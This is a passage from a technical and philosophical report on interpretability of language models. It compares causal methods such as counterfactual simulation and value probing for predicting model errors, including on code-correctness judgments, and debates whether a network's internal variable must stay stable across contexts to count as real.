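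But the same reasoning fails in context C, where the network stores the variable in g and f is always 0. Inserting that 0 into a prompt from A leaves the network undecided, so all its answers in C look unreliable even though they are right. Counterfactual simulation can't distinguish a variable the model has lost from one it now stores elsewhere. The ten settings may contain few cases where the variable is stored elsewhere, because the researchers chose changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy.

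### Why AUC-ROC is not transfer accuracy

In counterfactual simulation, only the source prompt is new. The verified prompts come from the training context, so the method doesn't test whether later layers still use the subspace when they process a new kind of prompt. This omission can matter a great deal, since Muratore and Mathis's subspaces worked much better when digit labels were in the source prompt than when they were in the base prompt.

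AUC-ROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If swaps succeed on 30% of the verified prompts for every correct answer and on 10% for every wrong one, AUC-ROC is a perfect 1.0, even though most swaps fail.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) measured a gap of this kind for a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to a particular name. When the prompts were reworded, the feature still perfectly distinguished prompts where the name was the right answer from prompts where it was absent, but removing the feature affected the model's output less than before. The paper concludes that the feature is good enough for monitoring the model but less reliable for controlling it.

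Successful prediction does not show that the model uses whatever made the prediction possible. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared many models trained on the same task, such as judging whether brackets are balanced. Certain attention patterns predicted which models would apply a hierarchical rule to new inputs, although interventions suggested that those patterns suppressed use of the rule. The paper argues that such predictions are still valuable.

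The choice of tasks is another limit. Huang and colleagues took every algorithm from earlier research, so they didn't have to discover what the model was computing. For MMLU and UnlearnHP, the algorithm covers only part of the task. Questions on law and algebra have little in common except their multiple-choice format, and the position of an answer doesn't show how the model chose it. The researchers think this is probably why causal methods did no better than confidence on the familiar MMLU questions.

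### A test on computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applied both methods to two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged with a single "Yes" or "No" whether each was correct. The judgments were often wrong (balanced accuracy was 57 to 74%), so it would be useful to know which to trust. DAS learned a six-dimensional subspace for the verdict from programs that the model had judged correctly, and counterfactual simulation used 16 of these programs as bases.

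The researchers trained each method on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on the other two. The table gives the average AUC-ROC for predicting whether a verdict is right.

| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Classifier on all activations | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
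| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen, the causal methods' scores dropped much less on new languages than the ordinary classifier's. Value probing beat the best non-causal method for each language pair by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). Random six-dimensional subspaces scored only 0.48 to 0.61 on new languages, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned ones, so value probing's small number of dimensions doesn't explain its advantage. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

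The methods generalized less well across different kinds of programming task. When Campos and colleagues trained on algorithmic puzzles and tested on practical tasks that use software libraries, all the trained methods for Qwen scored between 0.453 and 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. In the other direction, the two causal methods scored 0.680 and 0.695, only slightly above the 0.669 for confidence alone.

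Even with Qwen, much of the success came from recognizing programming problems on which the model is an unreliable judge. In comparisons between programs written for the same problem, every trained method scored about 0.62 on new languages. The subspace may therefore reflect how hard a problem is more than whether a particular judgment was wrong.

The two papers also differ on whether a high IIA makes a subspace a good predictor. On a poster, Huang and colleagues write that IIA "reliably predicts" whether outputs are correct, but their paper reports a positive correlation that disappears as IIA approaches 1. It also reports that some subspaces in early layers control the answer well but predict errors poorly. On new languages, subspaces in gpt-oss with an IIA of 0.91 to 0.95 predicted correct verdicts no better than random subspaces did, while some with an IIA of 0.54 to 0.64 did better.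 A subspace can control the verdict without predicting whether it is correct, because it can encode a wrong verdict as strongly as a right one.

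## Should stability across contexts decide whether a variable is real?

So far, this report has used transfer accuracy only as evidence. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers give generalization a larger role, which raises the question of whether stability across contexts is part of what it means for a network to have a variable. In the three-coordinate network, the f direction carries the variable in contexts A and B but not in C, where the network uses g instead. If stability is only evidence, f is a real variable despite failing the transfer test, but if stability is part of the definition, f isn't a real variable even in A, where the network's answers depend on it.

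### Implementation without generalization

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard propose a definition of implementation that does not require stability across contexts. A network implements an algorithm if some invertible function maps its activations to new coordinates, those coordinates can be grouped to match the algorithm's variables, and interventions on the groups and on the variables have matching effects. The definition is relative to a class of permitted functions, such as rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept it for any class, even one with no restrictions. Sutter and colleagues proved that without restrictions, nearly any network implements any algorithm.

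On this definition, a circuit can implement an algorithm without carrying out its steps. Take the task of judging whether two pairs of items have the same relation. The obvious algorithm works out whether each pair matches, then answers "yes" if the two results agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare it with a shortcut circuit, which gets its answer directly from all four items. The shortcut circuit also works out whether the first pair matches, but doesn't use the result.

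We can still recover the missing variable from this circuit, because the second pair match exactly when the circuit's answer agrees with its result for the first pair. We can also set the variable to "the second pair don't match" by changing the circuit's rule so that it answers "yes" exactly when the first pair don't match. This replaces a rule instead of overwriting a stored value, but it produces the output that the two-step algorithm predicts. The shortcut circuit therefore implements that algorithm under the definition.

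Many people would deny this, and Geiger, Harding and Icard trace this reluctance to intuitions about good explanation. They see nothing missing from the account if the aim is to explain one precisely described behaviour of one system at one time. But researchers almost never have such a narrow aim. They observe a few inputs and want to predict the answers to others, or to know what further training will do, and they often can't say exactly what the task includes. An explanation has to generalize to serve these purposes, but the network can implement the algorithm whether or not the explanation generalizes.

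### The child and the arrows

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the difference with a child who does this task. The child sees two different shapes and two different faces, and correctly says that the relation is the same. A psychologist supposes that the child uses the two-step algorithm, and replaces the faces with arrows that point up or down. If the child can tell up from down, the rest of the algorithm should work as before. If the child fails anyway, the researchers conclude that the first test did not measure the ability it was meant to measure. The child's internal state then represents sameness only "within some limited domain", if at all.

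A failure needn't mean that there was no variable. It may only narrow what the variable represents, and it may not even do that, because the arrows could disrupt either the steps that set the variable or the later steps that use it. These two problems are hard to separate in a child, but in a network one can separate them by copying the variable for the second pair from a trial with faces into a trial with arrows.

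| Network's own answers with arrows | Swap from faces into arrows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Works | One variable covers both |
| Right | Fails | The network has a separate variable for arrows, or another method |
| Wrong | Works | Later steps can use the variable, but arrows don't set it correctly |
| Wrong | Fails | The variable covers only faces, or arrows disrupt the later steps |

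In the third case, the comparison that sets the variable is limited, but the later steps would handle arrows correctly if they received the right value. Muratore and Mathis's multiple-choice subspaces illustrate the second case. Gemma 2 2B answered most digit-labelled questions correctly, but swaps into digit-labelled prompts failed more than half the time.

Success with arrows is also weaker evidence for the two-step algorithm than it seems, because the shortcut circuit handles arrows too once they arrive in the same form as the faces did. If the arrows arrive in a new form, the two differ in how much they have to learn. Suppose each learns by storing a response to every combination. The two-step algorithm needs four new entries, one for each ordered pair of arrows. The shortcut circuit needs 16, because it must store each pair of arrows with each of the four possible pairs of shapes. This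 fits Geiger, Harding and Icard's view that predicting behaviour in new situations requires knowing how a system learns as well as what it implements.

### Why should a variable extend to new inputs?

One argument for expecting transfer is that an algorithm can handle a new input only if the network converts that input into the values the algorithm works with. If a subspace is "native" to the way the network works, the network's own processing does this conversion. If a researcher has assembled the subspace from unrelated parts, there is little reason to expect it to contain the right value for a new input.

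Geiger, Harding and Icard add that learning systems tend to find compact solutions, and that compact solutions tend to generalize. They also cite suggestive evidence that networks start to generalize when algorithmic methods replace memorized answers. Huang and colleagues found that causal variables help predict errors on unfamiliar prompts, which is consistent with this view.

It is plausible that networks learn real variables that are stable across contexts and spurious ones that are not, but there are exceptions in both directions. Gemma 2 2B finds answers by their position in short lists, but relies on position much less in the middle of long ones. In Llama 3.1, the spurious link between topic and sentiment worked on new nouns and adjectives.

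"Native" also needs a definition independent of generalization, because the argument is circular if the word just means "works on new inputs". Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the preference for linear maps may be partly an attempt to capture nativeness, but they expect some native representations to have more complex shapes.

### Does representation require more than implementation?

One might accept the minimal definition of implementation and still want a stricter one for representation. Drawing on earlier work by Harding, Geiger, Harding and Icard give three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property in a given task:

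- It carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform the task.
- It can misrepresent the property.

None of these conditions requires a second context. The second condition seems enough to reject the (c + d) direction in context A, since c tracks the variable but never affects the output. On this view, a subspace is spurious because the network doesn't use it, and changing the context is only one way to find that out.

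But it isn't easy to say what the network uses. In Wu and colleagues' alternative description of the same network, c + d is one of three copies of the variable, two of which cancel. Changing c alone doesn't refute this description, because the changes to those two copies also cancel. Context B does refute it, because c + d no longer equals f there and so isn't a copy of f.

The best argument for making other contexts part of the definition is probably that a single context may not determine which directions carry the variable. But this definition has an awkward consequence in Makelov and colleagues' original toy network, where no prompt can separate c from f. Someone who defines a real variable by its stability across prompts would have to accept the disconnected combination as real there.

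Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argues that some neural networks have representations. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite him for the view that we are justified in claiming a network has a representation only if it plays a pivotal role in how the network generalizes. They call this a sensible restriction, at least for someone who wants to predict answers to unseen inputs.

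Shea reasons that if a network has merely fitted its training examples, we have little reason to speak of representation. If it also gets new examples right, that success needs further explanation. Often the new inputs produce activations in the same clusters as familiar inputs because both share a property relevant to the task. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce English text, sorted its inputs into vowels and consonants on the way to identifying individual sounds. What a cluster represents then helps explain why the network pronounces a new word correctly.

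However, the examples in this argument are new to the network, while the prompts in a transfer test are new to the alignment map. Both prompt templates may have appeared many times in a language model's training data, so a subspace could transfer between them without the model generalizing to anything new. A model could also generalize using a real variable that the researcher's subspace captures badly. Shea's condition therefore gives less support to a definition based on transfer accuracy than it first appears to.

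Sutter and colleagues focus on the alignment map and say that generalization should play a crucial role because it distinguishes understanding the network from memorizing training data. But they also hold that causal abstraction is uninformative without assumptions about how networks encode information, so they don't offer generalization as a complete definition.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière want a theory of content for neural networks to separate content from mere correlation, explain errors, identify which internal states carry the content, and help predict the effects of interventions. Transfer tests help separate content from correlation and predict the effects of interventions. They don't settle what counts as an error, because that depends on how widely the variable is supposed to apply.

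### Stable across which contexts?

A version of this problem arose in the theory of causal abstraction before anyone applied the theory to language models. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, examined an earlier definition, the exact transformation, which requires a high-level model to match a low-level one under a particular probability distribution over inputs. If two models each always run on one fixed input and allow no interventions, each is an exact transformation of the other, even if one describes an election and the other a thermostat. A map that sends every state of one model to the single observed state of the other satisfies the definition.

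Beckers and Halpern's first remedy is to require a match for every distribution over the low-level model's inputs, which they call a uniform transformation. But restricting the allowed interventions can still hide differences between models. In one of their examples, X₁ determines X₂ in the first model, while the two variables are independent in the second. If the only interventions allowed are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second, each model is a uniform transformation of the other. Context A is similar because every prompt in it gives c and f the same value.

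Their final definition prevents this by deriving the matching interventions from the map between states. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives another example showing that the original definition is too loose, in which a high-level model can remain an exact transformation after one of its causal links is deleted.

Stability across all contexts would not be enough to make a variable real, because the lookup table in Sutter and colleagues' proof is stable in this sense for every rival algorithm that solves the task. Requiring such stability would also be too strict, because it would exclude the position variable that Gemma uses in short lists.

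Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, propose an intermediate requirement that the abstraction hold for a set of relevant environments and interventions specified by researchers. Their method finds the map with the lowest worst-case error across environments within a chosen distance, or radius, of the observed data. A radius of zero gives an abstraction for one environment, and an infinite radius corresponds to a uniform one.

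Preparing for a wider range can reduce accuracy. In simple simulated systems, the robust map was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one when the data stayed the same, and more accurate once there was enough noise. On images of coloured digits with noise added to every sample, the average squared error was about 22,201 with a radius of zero, 48 with a radius of 20, and 215 with a radius of 62. Felekis and colleagues chose the radius of 20 because it performed best, so the 48 is somewhat optimistic, but the comparison still shows that preparing for too wide a range can increase error.

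This is hard to apply to prompts because a radius needs a measure of distance, and there is no obvious distance between a prompt that asks for "Yes" or "No" and one that asks for "True" or "False". Felekis and colleagues prove a bound for choosing a radius large enough to include the true distribution behind the observed data. This addresses sampling error, but it doesn't help decide which other contexts should count. The bound also shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With six variables, as in one of their simulations, halving the radius takes about 64 times as many samples.

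A researcher can't judge a subspace's stability using only the contexts where it works, since every subspace would then count as stable. The hypothesized algorithm is a better basis for choosing contexts. A claim that Alpaca computes "above the lower bound" covers any bracket and any order of the two bounds, whether or not the subspace works there. The researcher can also exclude prompts where the network can no longer do the task, because a subspace can't be expected to give right answers on them. The researcher can set both limits before measuring transfer accuracy.

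Within these limits, the choice still depends partly on purpose. Beckers and Halpern describe the permitted interventions as those "that we care about for some reason or other", and Geiger, Harding and Icard say that good explanations suit their users' goals. This is a reasonable way to choose between explanations, but it would be an odd way to define what is real, because a direction in an unchanged network could stop being a variable when researchers became interested in a new kind of prompt.

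### Unreal, or merely narrow?

It therefore seems better to call f a real variable with a limited scope. It carries the variable in contexts A and B, and denying this would leave the network's correct answers there unexplained. The combination of f and g carries the variable in all three contexts, which supports a more general claim without making the narrower one false.

Researchers can excuse any failure to generalize by calling the variable narrow. For example, one direction makes GPT-2 XL output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If they called it a variable for that one pair of facts, no test could count against the claim, but it would explain nothing about how the model recalls facts.

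However, having a narrow scope is different from depending on a correlation. Even a researcher who cares only about prompts where the network uses f can vary c independently among them. Swapping f still works on those prompts, while swapping c + d fails on half of the pairs. A variable for a limited domain should pass this kind of test within that domain.

Narrowing the variable's scope also changes what counts as a mistake. If the child's variable represents sameness in general, the child misrepresents a pair of arrows, but if it represents only the sameness of shapes and faces, arrows are outside its scope and the child makes no such error. A researcher who excluded every failure this way would be left with a variable that can never be wrong, which violates the third condition for representation.

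Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar problem within a single context. Suppose a network follows the two-step algorithm except on one pair of items, which it wrongly treats as matching. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, but under that algorithm the network misrepresents nothing. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, perhaps because simpler algorithms tend to predict better, or because the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it.

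The same reasoning can limit how far one narrows a variable's scope. "Lists of up to three statements" is a useful scope because it is short and lets us predict results on lists nobody has tested. If the scope is just the 412 prompts on which a subspace happened to work, we can't use it to predict results on any other prompt.

### Limiting the map instead

Under a rival proposal, a variable is real only if a sufficiently simple alignment map can isolate it. This criterion excludes lookup tables without requiring tests in new contexts.

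The unresolved debate about probes produced several ways to account for their complexity. Sutter and colleagues list, among others, controlling for how much a probe can memorize, reporting accuracy alongside complexity, and measuring description length. Researchers have already applied the first to causal abstraction, where they can check how well the same method fits an arbitrary variable.

Description length is especially relevant because it connects simplicity with generalization. One way to measure it is to reveal the examples one at a time and charge −log₂ p bits for each, where p is the probability that the current map gives to the right answer. With two possible answers, a map that never improves on chance costs 1,000 bits for 1,000 swaps. A map that is at chance for the first 100 swaps and then gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 costs

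100 + 900 × 0.074 ≈ 167 bits

The measure favors maps that can be learned from few examples, even if they have many parameters. If the later examples came from a new context, it would also favor maps that transfer to that context. So the two criteria overlap more than they first seem to.

Limiting the map and testing on new inputs can still disagree, as the shortcut circuit shows. Suppose a layer holds only the circuit's result for the first pair and its answer, each coded as 1 or −1. The product of the two numbers then encodes whether the second pair match. Suppose both numbers are 1 in the base. If the source differs in only one of them, the product changes, so the swap should flip the answer. If the source differs in both, the product stays the same, so the answer should too. But a linear swap adds the effects of the two differences, so if each is enough to flip the answer alone, both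 together will also flip it. No linear map can therefore isolate this variable, whereas a non-linear one works on all 16 possible inputs. Limiting the map to linear ones rules the variable out, which fits the intuition that the circuit never compares the second pair, but testing on new inputs does not rule it out.

The limit is hard to choose, though. Sutter and colleagues lean toward linear maps because the accuracy of these maps on Pythia follows the model's own performance more closely, but they say they can't formally justify this intuition. Even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so they suspect these maps may also learn part of the task. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues recommend trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, because models may use complex representations, and then checking rigorously for spurious pathways.

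The table compares the two criteria on four earlier examples. The last column gives the verdict that a good criterion should reproduce.

| Candidate variable | Can a linear map isolate it? | Does it work in the new contexts? | Does the network use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f in the three-coordinate network | Yes | In B, but not in C | Yes, in A and B |
| c + d in the same network | Yes | Not in B | No |
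| Second pair match, in the shortcut circuit | No | Yes | Not as a separate step |
| Topic as a cause of sentiment, in Llama 3.1 | Yes | Yes, with new words | No |

Requiring both simplicity and stability in every context would reject f, which the network uses, and accept the link between topic and sentiment, which it doesn't use. Requiring stability in only some contexts would accept f, but it would also accept c + d if the researcher happened to choose a context where c still matches the variable. The reason for failure distinguishes f from c + d. In context C, f fails because the network represents the variable elsewhere. In context B, the network still uses f, and c + d fails because c no longer matches the variable.
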